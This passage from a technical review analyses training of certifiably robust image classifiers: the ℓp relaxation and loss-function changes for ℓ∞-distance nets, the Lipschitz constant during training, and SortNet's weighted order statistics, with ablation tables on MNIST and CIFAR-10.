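| Relaxation | Identity start | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | none | 28.21% | 8.42% | 7.02% |
| yes | no | none | 55.63% | 35.28% | 32.56% |
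| yes | yes | none | 56.15% | 35.96% | 32.71% |
| yes | yes | ℓ2 | 53.64% | 32.12% | 29.01% |
| yes | yes | ℓp | 56.80% | 37.46% | 33.30% |

ℓp relaxation accounts for 25.5 of the 26.3 points gained in certified accuracy. The network trained without it was a poor classifier in every respect. Its PGD accuracy was only 8.42%, so a tighter certificate could not have helped much.

The identity start added 0.15 points and ℓp weight decay another 0.59. Both gains are smaller than the spread among eight SortNet runs that Zhang and colleagues later trained at the same radius, which ranged from 39.29% to 40.39%. Ordinary ℓ2 decay did clearer harm, scoring 3.7 points lower than no decay. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the ℓ2 norm and the ℓ∞ distance, but the ablation does not test that explanation directly. The identity start mattered much more for hybrid networks.

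The ablation does not measure the effect of mean-shift normalization, because every row includes it. Zhang and colleagues say only that the shift alone already helps the optimization. The table also has no row with the identity start or weight decay but without relaxation, so the order in which the remedies were added may affect how much of the improvement is attributed to each. The identity start, for example, might give a directly trained network some of the benefit that the table assigns to relaxation. All the rows use the same architecture and radius, and all use the hinge loss, which later proved to be a poor match for the relaxation.

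Later choices by the same group give some further evidence about which remedies are necessary.

| Remedy | First paper | Follow-up | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓp relaxation | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean-shift normalization | yes | yes | yes |
| Identity-map initialization | yes | yes | no |
| ℓp weight decay | yes | no | no |

In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues dropped the ℓp decay to keep training simple, but a new loss function still gave much better results. For SortNet, they returned to a plain Gaussian initialization and used no decay on the SortNet layers. Because SortNet has different units, its results do not show what the identity initialization would contribute there. They kept the range of p from 8 to 1,000 without tuning it.

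The relaxation only delays the sparse gradients. By the end of the second phase, training again updates only the few weights in each neuron with the largest differences, so the network can no longer change much. SortNet's random masking helps slightly, because when the input with the largest value is masked, the next largest receives the gradient. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues list finding better optimization algorithms for non-smooth units with sparse gradients as an open problem.

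## The loss function and the Lipschitz constant during training

The ℓp relaxation made ℓ∞-distance nets trainable, but a relaxed network is not 1-Lipschitz. The first paper still trained it with a loss function designed for 1-Lipschitz networks. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues identified this mismatch as a main cause of the modest early results and replaced the loss function. With the same six-layer architecture, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%.

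### Why the hinge loss only raised the average margin

The first paper used the hinge loss,

loss = average over training images of max(θ − margin, 0).

An image adds to the loss only while its margin is below the threshold θ. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a prediction at radius ε when the margin exceeds 2ε, so a threshold slightly above 16/255 (about 0.063) should be enough for a radius of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues used 80/255 (about 0.314), five times as much. Their code page, *L inf dist net v2*, lists the same setting as a training radius of 0.1569 (40/255).

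After 800 epochs of training, only 1.62% of the CIFAR-10 training images had a margin above θ, and after 4,000 epochs the share was still below 2.5%. Not every image could reach this threshold, because two images of different classes that are less than 0.314 apart in ℓ∞ distance cannot both have a margin of 0.314 in a 1-Lipschitz network, and the closest such pair in CIFAR-10 is only about 0.212 apart.

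For every image below the threshold, the hinge loss is simply θ − margin. If nearly all images are below it, the total is close to

θ − (average margin).

The threshold is now a constant that does not affect the gradient, and the radius ε does not appear in the loss. Training therefore raises the average margin, whether or not this certifies more images.

Suppose two images have margins of 0.07 and 0.20, so both predictions are certified at 8/255. An update that changes the margins to 0.05 and 0.25 raises the average margin from 0.135 to 0.15 and lowers the loss with θ = 0.314. But the first image is no longer certified, and the update gains no certificate in return because the second image already had one. With θ = 0.063, the loss would have risen from zero, and gradient descent would have avoided this update.

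In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues tried lowering the threshold, but this reduced certified accuracy on the test images. Below about 48/255, certified accuracy on the training images also fell, which poor generalization cannot explain. A threshold closer to 16/255 describes the goal more accurately, so it should have raised certified accuracy on the training images.

### The Lipschitz constant of the relaxed network

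The cause is the relaxation. As the second section explained, a layer of ℓp-distance neurons with d inputs is d^(1/p)-Lipschitz under ℓ∞, since d changes of size ε have an ℓp norm of d^(1/p) · ε. These factors multiply from layer to layer. In the CIFAR-10 network, the first layer has 3,072 inputs and each of the five further layers has 5,120, which gives a bound of

3,072^(1/p) · 5,120^(5/p).

At p = 8 the first factor is 2.73 and each of the others is 2.91, so their product is about 568. The table shows the bound over the 800 epochs of the original schedule. The last column gives the radius that a margin of 16/255 certifies under this bound, in units of 1/255.

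| p | Reached at about epoch | Bound on the Lipschitz constant | Radius certified by a margin of 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 568 | 0.014 steps |
| 16 | 190 | 24 | 0.34 steps |
| 32 | 290 | 4.9 | 1.6 steps |
| 64 | 380 | 2.2 | 3.6 steps |
| 1,000 | 750 | 1.05 | 7.6 steps |
| ∞ | 751 | 1 | 8 steps |

The bound stays above 2 for about half of the training. For the five-layer MNIST network, whose first layer has only 784 inputs, the bound starts at about 165.

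A network with such a large constant can easily produce margins of 16/255. Images with these margins stop adding to the hinge loss, although a tiny perturbation may still change their predictions. As p rises, the constant falls and the margins shrink. During the 4,000-epoch run, Zhang and colleagues observed that the share of training images with margins above the threshold dropped sharply once p started to rise, and never rose again while the relaxation lasted. By then the gradients were becoming sparse, so training could no longer move the weights far enough to recover.

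This also explains the threshold of 80/255. A higher threshold keeps more images in the loss during the early epochs, when the weights can still change. Its drawback is that later in training almost no image can reach it, so the loss measures only the average margin.

### Measuring the constant on real images

The bound of 568 could be too loose to matter. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, notes that multiplying the layers' constants typically greatly overestimates the constant of the whole network.

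Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on two trained CIFAR-10 networks, one for each loss function. They set p back to 8 without changing the weights. For each test image and each class, they then ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent to find the perturbation within radius 1/255 that changed the class's score the most. Dividing the largest change by 1/255 gives an estimate of the Lipschitz constant near that image.

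| Loss used in training | Average over test images | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 123.5 | 168.4 |
| New loss | 121.5 | 183.4 |

The averages are about a fifth of the bound, and the largest value is about a third. The attack can miss the worst perturbation, so these are lower estimates, and the true values may be closer to 568. Either way, the constant is far above 1 near real images. With a constant of 123.5, a change of one colour step in each pixel value can move a score by 0.48, which exceeds even the large threshold of 0.314.

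The measurement used weights from the end of training, but p was 8 only during the first 100 epochs, when the weights were different. It therefore shows that the relaxation can produce a large constant with realistic weights, but not how large the constant was in those epochs.

The table also shows that the relaxed network's average sensitivity is almost the same with the new loss function as with the hinge loss. The improvement must therefore come from the new loss still working when the Lipschitz constant is large.

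### Cross-entropy with a clipped hinge loss

For an image with correct class y and scores g(x), the new loss is

λ · CE(s · g(x), y) + min{ max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1 }.

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. It turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

CE(z, y) = log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …) − z_y.

Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so every image always contributes to the loss, whatever the network's Lipschitz constant. It also has a nonzero gradient for all ten scores, while the hinge loss has one only for the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

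The factor s is a single number trained along with the weights. An ordinary network can enlarge its scores by increasing the weights of its last layer, but an ℓ∞-distance net has no weights that multiply their inputs. Suppose an image's correct score exceeds each of the nine others by 0.063, just enough for a certificate at 8/255. With s = 1, the correct class gets a probability of 10.6% and the cross-entropy is 2.25, slightly below the 2.30 of a uniform guess. With s = 50, the probability is 72% and the loss is 0.33. Zhang and colleagues start s at 1 and give it a fifth of the normal learning rate because it rescales the whole output. They can discard it after training because multiplying every score by the same positive number changes neither the prediction nor the certified radius.

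Other work on Lipschitz networks has examined the same factor. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) expands the two-class cross-entropy of a single output f(x) with scale τ as

log 2 − y·τ·f(x)/2 + terms of order τ²f(x)².

When the output scale s is small, the loss is almost linear in the output, so it favours a large average margin, as the degenerate hinge loss does. A larger s puts more weight on accuracy. Multiplying the output of a 1-Lipschitz network by s also makes the network s-Lipschitz. *LiST* (2026), a paper on calibration (how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies), finds that calibration error varies similarly with a network's Lipschitz constant and with the scale applied to a trained 1-Lipschitz network.

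The other half of the loss is a hinge loss divided by θ and clipped at 1. For θ = 48/255 (0.188), the value used for a radius of 8/255, it behaves as follows:

| Margin | Plain hinge loss divided by θ | Clipped hinge loss | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 2.06 | 1 | no |
| 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.84 | no |
| 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | yes |

The clipped version is constant for misclassified images, so only correctly classified images below the threshold receive a gradient from it. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for the clipping. First, cross-entropy already trains the network on the misclassified images. Second, these images have little chance of becoming robust late in training, when the gradients are sparse, so more training on them is wasted effort. Third, the clipped loss is closer to the quantity of interest, which is 0 for an image with a certificate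 and 1 for an image without one, however badly the network misclassifies it.

The weight on cross-entropy, λ, decreases during training, so the clipped hinge loss gains influence as the network's Lipschitz constant approaches 1. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, λ is 0.1 while p is 8. It then falls exponentially to 0.0005 while p rises to 1,000, and is zero for the last 50 epochs, when p is infinite. The clipped hinge loss has no gradient for images that are misclassified or whose margin exceeds the threshold of 0.188. While the Lipschitz constant is above 100, many correctly classified images probably exceed that threshold, so most of the early gradient probably comes from cross-entropy, even with a weight of only 0.1.

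TRADES and MMA, two losses for adversarial training, already mixed cross-entropy with a robustness term. Zhang and colleagues differ mainly in tying the mixture to the relaxation schedule, because they wanted to fix the optimization.

### The gain on an unchanged architecture

Zhang and colleagues compared both losses at five test settings. For the three that the first paper had not covered (MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 16/255), they ran that paper's code and searched for the best hinge threshold. The results for the new loss are medians of eight runs. All accuracies are in percent.

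| Test set and ε | Loss | θ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | hinge | 0.8 | 98.66 | 97.79 | 97.70 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | new | 0.6 | 98.93 | 98.03 | 97.95 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | hinge | 0.9 | 98.54 | 94.71 | 92.64 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | new | 0.9 | 98.56 | 94.73 | 93.20 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | hinge | 32/255 | 60.33 | 51.45 | 50.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | new | 20/255 | 60.61 | 54.28 | 54.12 |
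| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | hinge | 80/255 | 56.80 | 37.46 | 33.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | new | 48/255 | 54.30 | 41.84 | 40.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | hinge | 128/255 | 55.05 | 26.02 | 19.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | new | 80/255 | 48.50 | 32.73 | 29.04 |

On CIFAR-10 the gain in certified accuracy grows with the radius, from 3.2 points at 2/255 to 6.8 at 8/255 and 9.8 at 16/255. On MNIST, where training with the hinge loss already gave a certified accuracy above 92%, the gain is at most 0.6 points.

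The clean accuracies are consistent with the hinge loss barely depending on ε. Doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy only from 56.80% to 55.05% with the hinge loss, but from 54.30% to 48.50% with the new loss. The new loss reduces accuracy on unperturbed images but increases the number of certified images.

The gain is partly actual robustness and partly a tighter certificate. At 8/255, PGD accuracy rises by 4.4 points, and the gap between PGD and certified accuracy narrows from 4.2 points to 1.8. The split is approximate, because the hinge networks were attacked with 20 steps of PGD and the new ones with 100. A stronger attack could only lower the hinge networks' PGD accuracy, so the gain in actual robustness may be larger.

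Besides changing the loss, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.03, dropped the ℓp weight decay, shifted the training images by up to 3 pixels instead of 4, and trained on CIFAR-10 for 1,300 epochs instead of 800. Longer training explains little of the gain, since 800 epochs already gave a certified accuracy of 39.61%. The 800-epoch run takes about 3.7 hours on one graphics card, according to *L inf dist net v2*, and at the speeds listed there 1,300 epochs would take a little over six hours.

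### Which parts of the loss matter

Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with five losses to isolate the effect of each part of the loss, and tuned the settings for each loss separately. They ran each version five times and report the medians.

| Loss | Best settings | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ = 80/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | s = 1 | 55.58% | 33.23% |
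| Cross-entropy with a margin threshold | θ = 32/255 | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, fixed λ | θ = 48/255, λ = 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, decaying λ | θ = 48/255, λ from 0.1 to nearly 0 | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Cross-entropy alone is no better than the hinge loss. It avoids the hinge loss's problem in the early epochs, but with s = 1 and the small scores that an ℓ∞-distance net produces late in training, it is nearly linear and so has the same weakness. Subtracting a threshold from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy adds some information about ε and gains about 1.6 points.

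Adding the clipped hinge loss produces the large gain, from 34.91% to 39.24%. Letting λ decay adds another 0.8 points, about twice the standard deviation of the runs with fixed λ.

The hinge loss numbers match those in the first paper to the second decimal, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of retraining the network with the new learning rate and schedule. The ablation therefore does not show how those changes affect the results with the hinge loss. Zhang and colleagues did use the new settings for cross-entropy alone, and the resulting 33.23% suggests that the settings alone do not explain the improvement.

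The comparison omits one direct fix, a hinge threshold that starts high and falls with the Lipschitz constant. Under the bound of 568, the threshold would have to start at about 35.6 to guarantee a radius of 8/255. Few images would probably reach that margin, so the loss would again reward only the average margin. A threshold based on the measured constant might work better, but the constant would have to be estimated during training.

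With a fixed λ, the results depend strongly on its value:

| Fixed λ | Certified accuracy (standard deviation) | Clean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.67% (0.25) | 58.99% (0.35) |
| 0.05 | 38.82% (0.14) | 56.50% (0.25) |
| 0.02 | 39.24% (0.37) | 53.51% (0.40) |
| 0.01 | 38.05% (1.31) | 50.48% (1.83) |
| 0.005 | 37.03% (2.64) | 47.51% (5.03) |
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Without cross-entropy, the network does no better than guessing among ten classes. An untrained network misclassifies most images, and the clipped hinge loss gives those images no gradient, so training cannot start. A small positive weight on cross-entropy lets training start, but the results vary widely between runs. A larger weight, λ = 0.1, gives higher clean accuracy than the original hinge loss (58.99% against 56.80%) and raises certified accuracy by 4.4 points.

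### Sensitivity to the settings

A decaying λ removes most of this sensitivity. Zhang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of starting and final values, and certified accuracy was above 39% for all of them and above 39.75% for half. The threshold matters somewhat more. The table gives certified accuracy at 8/255 for eight thresholds, each the median of three runs.

| Threshold θ | Certified accuracy |
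|---|---|
| 24/255 | 35.23% |
| 32/255 | 38.47% |
| 40/255 | 39.55% |
| 48/255 | 40.06% |
| 56/255 | 39.46% |
| 64/255 | 39.05% |
| 72/255 | 38.68% |
| 80/255 | 38.31% |

Even at the first paper's threshold of 80/255, the new loss certifies 38.31% of the test images, five points more than the hinge loss. The lower threshold therefore accounts for less than two points of the gain.

On the training images, the best threshold is now close to 16/255, as the margin certificate implies, and the highest certified accuracy is about 10 points above what the hinge loss reached. The best threshold for the test images is still three times as high, probably because margins tend to be smaller on new images. A network that only just certifies its training images would therefore fail to certify many test images.

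Zhang and colleagues chose θ and the two values of λ with a coarse grid search. The main result uses the threshold with the highest test score in the table, so selection may have raised the 40.06% slightly. Thresholds of 40/255 and 56/255 give scores about half a point lower, which suggests that any such effect is small compared with the 6.8-point gain.

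## SortNet and its weighted order statistics

An ℓ∞-distance neuron uses only the largest difference between its inputs and its weights, while a SortNet unit combines the differences of every rank. Zhang and colleagues proposed SortNet after tracing the success of GroupSort networks and ℓ∞-distance nets to their use of order statistics, which bounded linear layers cannot approximate.

### The unit and its Lipschitz constant

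A SortNet unit with d inputs has d shifts b₁, …, b_d and d weights w₁, …, w_d. It adds a shift to each input, applies an activation σ, sorts the results from largest to smallest and takes a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁·v₍₁₎ + w₂·v₍₂₎ + … + w_d·v₍d₎, where v_i = σ(x_i + b_i) and |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ 1.

Here v₍k₎ is the k-th largest of the values v₁, …, v_d, and σ is any 1-Lipschitz activation. A SortNet unit has a shift for each input and a weight for each rank, so unlike in an ordinary neuron, an input's weight can change from one image to the next.

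The three-input neuron from the second section had weights (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and input (0.6, 0.4, 0.7). As a SortNet unit, it has shifts (−0.2, −0.5, −0.9) and uses the absolute value as its activation. This gives the values 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, which sort to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With rank weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the output is 0.28 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.33.

To see that the unit is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞, change every input by at most ε. The shifts are constants and σ is 1-Lipschitz, so no v_i moves by more than ε. Each order statistic then also moves by at most ε, as the fourth section showed. The output therefore moves by at most

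|w₁|·ε + … + |w_d|·ε ≤ ε.

Stacking layers preserves the 1-Lipschitz property, as it does in ℓ∞-distance nets, so a SortNet of any depth is 1-Lipschitz and half its margin is a certified radius.

### How the unit reproduces earlier networks

The unit computes max |x_i + b_i| when its activation is the absolute value and it puts weight 1 on the largest value and 0 on the others. This is an ℓ∞-distance neuron with weight vector −b, without the bias. The next layer can add the bias to its own shifts, and the network adds a final constant to each score.

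A SortNet can reproduce the GroupSort networks of Anil and colleagues by using very different shifts for different inputs. Suppose all inputs lie between −10 and 10 and σ leaves its input unchanged. With shifts 0, −100, −200 and so on, the shifted inputs are always in the same order, so sorting does nothing and the unit computes an ordinary weighted sum plus a constant.

When the values in each group share a shift and the groups' shifts are far enough apart, sorting rearranges values only within groups. For (3, 5, 2, −1) and shifts (0, 0, −100, −100), the shifted values are (3, 5, −98, −101). Sorting gives (5, 3, −98, −101), and removing the shifts leaves (5, 3, 2, −1), the MaxMin output from the fourth section. The SortNet layer then applies the weights of the next affine layer to these values. The SortNet has the same width and depth as the GroupSort network, but the two match only for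 inputs in a known range.

SortNet is more flexible than GroupSort because each unit has its own shifts. A large positive shift moves an input to the top of the ranking, where the unit can select it by putting all its weight on the largest value. A large negative shift moves an input to the bottom, where a weight of zero removes it. In a GroupSort network, all units in the next layer receive the same sorted values, so any such shift affects all of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this interference can waste neurons.

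SortNet can also be far more compact than an ℓ∞-distance net. One unit with weight 1 on the 392nd largest value computes a median of 784 pixels. The two-layer ℓ∞-distance net from the fourth section needed about 10^234 hidden neurons to compute the same median.

### Why the general form is impractical

This flexibility means the general unit needs much more computation. A GroupSort layer sorts its values once per image, while each SortNet unit sorts its own shifted copy of the inputs. A layer with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 units would sort 5,120 lists of 5,120 numbers for every image. Sorting such a list takes roughly 12 comparisons per number, while finding its maximum takes one. Learned rank weights would also double the number of parameters, and training would have to keep the sum of their absolute values below 1.

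GroupSort networks also become hard to train when the groups are large, according to earlier findings cited by Zhang and colleagues. In a 2022 talk, they explain that M layers with groups of size G can reproduce one layer with groups of size G^M, but this makes the network deeper, and depth makes MaxMin networks hard to train.

The practical SortNet keeps the full ranking and fixes the weights instead, so only the shifts are trainable. An argument in the talk supports this choice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that biases are much more important than weights, because a MaxMin network that represents a Boolean function needs its weights only to select inputs. The proof covers only MaxMin networks and Boolean functions, so it only suggests that the same is true for SortNet on images.

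### Geometric weights

In the practical version, the weight of the k-th largest value is

w_k = (1 − ρ)·ρ^(k−1),

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses before training. Each weight is ρ times the one before it. The weights are positive and add up to 1 − ρ^d, which is never more than 1, so the Lipschitz guarantee holds without any constraint during training.

| ρ | Largest value | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All others together |
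|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.850 | 0.128 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.210 | 0.063 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

At ρ = 0 the largest value has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, so with the absolute value as activation the unit is an ℓ∞-distance neuron. No other value of ρ gives an ℓ∞-distance neuron. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the practical SortNet is still at least as expressive as the ℓ∞-distance net, but this assumes that ρ can be zero, and in their experiments ρ is a fixed positive number.

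A unit with ρ = 0.3, for instance, cannot copy an input. Even if a large shift keeps that input at the top of the ranking, the output rises by only 0.7 when the input rises by 1. After five such layers, the input's effect would shrink to 0.7^5, or about 17%, of its original size.

Extra width fixes this. If m units in the layer below carry each value, and a unit in the next layer shifts all m copies equally, the copies occupy m neighbouring ranks and their weights add up. The unit then behaves as if each value appeared once and ρ were replaced by ρ^m. With three copies of each value, ρ = 0.3 becomes 0.027, and with five copies 0.0024. A practical SortNet can therefore approximate any ℓ∞-distance net as closely as desired, but it needs several times the width. At equal width, neither kind of network can represent every function the other can.

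### Random masks in place of sorting

The weights form a geometric series because this makes it possible to estimate the output without sorting. Keep each value v_i with probability 1 − ρ, independently of the others, replace the rest with zero, and return the largest value that remains:

estimate = max over i of s_i·v_i, where s_i is 1 with probability 1 − ρ and 0 with probability ρ.

The estimate equals the k-th largest value when the mask removes the k − 1 larger values and keeps the k-th. This happens with probability ρ^(k−1)·(1 − ρ), which is w_k. The average of the estimate over all masks is therefore w₁·v₍₁₎ + w₂·v₍₂₎ + …, the output of the unit. Equal values can be ranked in any order without changing the result.

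For the values 5, 3 and 1 and ρ = 0.5, the possible results are:

| Mask | Probability | Estimate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps 5 | 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| removes 5, keeps 3 | 1/4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| removes 5 and 3, keeps 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| removes all three | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The average is 3.375, the same as 0.5·5 + 0.25·3 + 0.125·1 from the formula for the weights.

The values must not be negative. If they were −1 and −3, a mask that removed either one would return 0, which is larger than both. Using the absolute value as the activation prevents this. The derivation agrees with that of Zhang and colleagues, apart from a notation error in theirs. Their proposition keeps each value with probability 1 − ρ, while their proof labels the random mask as if that probability were ρ. The probabilities in the proof are correct.

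The estimate is unbiased for a single unit but not for a whole network, because later layers apply absolute values and maxima to a random input. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes the distance between the estimate above and 3.375. With the exact output as input, the distance would be 0. With random masks, the possible distances are 1.625, 0.375, 2.375 and 3.375, and their expected value is 1.625. Masked training therefore optimizes a somewhat different network from the one used for testing, as does dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

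All units in a layer share the same mask, so masking an input is the same as removing a unit from the layer below. Each training step therefore trains a smaller ℓ∞-distance net. With ρ = 0.3, each hidden layer keeps about 3,584 of its 5,120 units, and the step uses about 49% of the weights between two hidden layers. This makes SortNet train faster per epoch than an ℓ∞-distance net of the same size.

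Zhang and colleagues divide each batch of 512 images into 16 groups of 32 and draw one mask per group, because graphics cards work most efficiently when many images go through the same calculation. They report almost the same test results with a separate mask for every image. They do not mask the input image, so the first layer is trained as an ordinary ℓ∞-distance layer.

### The output and certificate at test time

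At test time, the network computes each unit's weighted sum directly instead of using random masks. It includes only the ten largest values in the sum, which it can find without a full sort. The omitted terms add up to at most ρ^10 times the largest value.

| ρ | Largest possible omission, as a fraction of the largest value |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.3 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Zhang and colleagues say that a short list is enough to bring the error below numerical precision. For the usual 32-bit numbers, whose relative rounding error is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, ten values are enough at ρ = 0.15 but not at ρ = 0.3.

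The certificate holds even if this error is large. Leaving out the later ranks amounts to setting their weights to zero, which can only lower the sum of the absolute weights. The truncated network is therefore itself a 1-Lipschitz SortNet, and its margins certify its own predictions. The certificate is deterministic, apart from rounding error, but like any margin certificate it can understate the true radius.

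Strictly, the certificate applies to the truncated network, not the full SortNet. In a six-layer network, their scores differ by at most 6·ρ^10 times the largest value in the network, because later layers do not amplify errors. At ρ = 0.15 this is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of that value, which is negligible compared with the margin of 0.063 required for a certificate at 8/255.

Finding the ten largest values takes longer than finding the maximum. Certifying the CIFAR-10 test set takes 8.0 seconds with SortNet and 1.7 seconds with the ℓ∞-distance net.

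### Gradients, relaxation and loss

Using more than one rank also spreads the gradient. The table compares the size of the gradient that each weight or shift receives in the neuron from the previous section on training, whose four differences were 0.40, 0.36, 0.20 and 0.04.

| Unit | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ distance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ℓp distance, p = 8 | 0.729 | 0.349 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
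| ℓp distance, p = 32 | 0.968 | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| SortNet, ρ = 0.3 | 0.700 | 0.210 | 0.063 | 0.019 |

The SortNet row averages over masks. For a single mask, the whole gradient goes to the largest value the mask keeps, so different shifts receive the gradient in different steps.

The ℓp relaxation distributes the gradient by the size of each difference, whereas SortNet distributes it by rank. If the second difference were 0.04 instead of 0.36, its gradient under the ℓp distance would be almost zero even at p = 8, but its gradient under SortNet would still be 0.21 if it kept its rank. The relaxation also disappears by the end of training, while the SortNet weights remain in the final network.

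The relaxation is still needed because at ρ = 0.3 the three largest values receive 97% of the gradient, and a unit has up to 5,120 inputs. Zhang and colleagues replace the maximum over the kept values with their ℓp norm and raise p from 8 to 1,000, as for the ℓ∞-distance net. On CIFAR-10, p rises between epochs 200 and 2,950 of 3,000, and on MNIST between epochs 100 and 1,450 of 1,500. The masked estimate is unbiased only for a true maximum, so the derivation above is exact only in the last 50 epochs, when p is infinite.

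Masking slightly lowers the Lipschitz constant of the relaxed network, because each unit has fewer active inputs. At p = 8, masking with ρ = 0.15 lowers the bound for the CIFAR-10 network from 568 to about 513. SortNet training therefore still needs a loss that works with a large Lipschitz constant, and it uses the cross-entropy and hinge combination from the previous section. The hinge term is 0 for misclassified images instead of 1, but the gradients are the same because the term is constant for those images in both versions.

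The weight λ on cross-entropy falls to a hundredth of its initial value while p rises. Zhang and colleagues choose the initial value roughly in proportion to 1/ε, because the gradient of the hinge term is proportional to 1/θ and the best threshold θ tends to grow with ε. On CIFAR-10, λ starts at 1.0 for a radius of 2/255 and at 0.2 for 8/255.

### Gain over the ℓ∞-distance net

The SortNets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 have the same layers and number of parameters as the ℓ∞-distance nets. The main results tables in the SortNet paper list the best certified accuracy among eight SortNet runs, although these figures are described as medians in the text. For the ℓ∞-distance net, the tables list the median of eight runs, which Zhang and colleagues report in the follow-up. An appendix to the SortNet paper gives every run, so medians can be compared with medians. All accuracies are in percent.

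| Test set and ε | ρ | Clean, ℓ∞-distance net | Clean, SortNet | Certified, ℓ∞-distance net | Certified, SortNet | Best SortNet run | Gain in median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.3 | 98.93 | 99.01 | 97.95 | 98.07 | 98.14 | 0.12 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.25 | 98.56 | 98.59 | 93.20 | 93.38 | 93.40 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.25 | 60.61 | 65.83 | 54.12 | 56.22 | 56.67 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.15 | 54.30 | 54.45 | 40.06 | 40.08 | 40.39 | 0.02 |

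At 8/255 SortNet has no measurable advantage over the ℓ∞-distance net. Four of its eight runs were above the ℓ∞-distance net's median and four were below. The main table shows a gain of 0.33 points there, but nearly all of it comes from comparing a best run with a median. On MNIST the gains are tiny, at 12 and 18 of the 10,000 test images, but fairly consistent, since seven of the eight runs beat the ℓ∞-distance net's median at each radius.

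On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, even the worst SortNet run certified 55.97% of the test images, almost two points more than the ℓ∞-distance net, and clean accuracy rose by more than five points. SortNet's best run also has a higher PGD accuracy, 57.03% compared with 54.28%. At 8/255 the corresponding PGD accuracies are 41.50% and 41.84%, so a tighter certificate could not show SortNet to be more robust there.

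On TinyImageNet, Zhang and colleagues tested SortNet only with an ordinary classifier head. Its median certified accuracy at 1/255 was 17.46%, compared with 16.31% for an ℓ∞-distance net with the same kind of head. An ℓ∞-distance net without a head reached only 11.04% in their grid search, but comparing SortNet with that net would include the effect of the head. They report no ImageNet result for an ℓ∞-distance net.

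### How much of the gain comes from the new unit

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of ρ by training CIFAR-10 networks with values from 0 to 0.5, eight times each, while keeping all other settings the same. They did this at both radii, with and without a classifier head. Intermediate values gave the best results in every case, and certified accuracy typically peaked at about ρ = 0.3. They report that the gain over ρ = 0 was often more than five points and conclude that the additional order statistics make SortNet the better Lipschitz network.

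These gains are much larger than those in the table above because the networks with ρ = 0 were poorly trained. They are ℓ∞-distance nets trained with settings suited to SortNet, while the 40.06% at 8/255 came from settings tuned for the ℓ∞-distance net. If the gap at 8/255 was about five points, the network with ρ = 0 certified only about 35% of the test images. Better training settings would then add about five points to the same architecture, as much as a positive ρ adds under the SortNet settings.

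SortNet starts from plain Gaussian weights instead of the near-copies used in the ℓ∞-distance net. Its training uses an initial learning rate of 0.02 instead of 0.03 and runs for 3,000 epochs instead of 1,300. The longer training probably does not suit the ℓ∞-distance net, which did no better with 3,000 epochs even under its own settings. Random masks may protect SortNet from overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they act like dropout.

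Training time does not explain SortNet's gain at 2/255. When Zhang and colleagues trained it for 1,800 epochs without retuning anything else, training took less total time than for the ℓ∞-distance net, and SortNet still certified 56.05% at 2/255, 1.9 points more. At 8/255 it certified 39.81%, a quarter of a point less than the ℓ∞-distance net.

The new unit therefore gains about two points at the small CIFAR-10 radius and almost nothing at the other three settings, at least when training is well tuned for both networks. The two-point gain could come from the added order statistics or from noise in training, because a positive ρ introduces both. To separate these effects, one could train a network on the exact weighted sum of its ten largest values, which would add the order statistics without the noise. One could also train an ℓ∞-distance net with random masks and test it with the plain maximum,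 to measure the effect of the noise alone. Zhang and colleagues report neither experiment.

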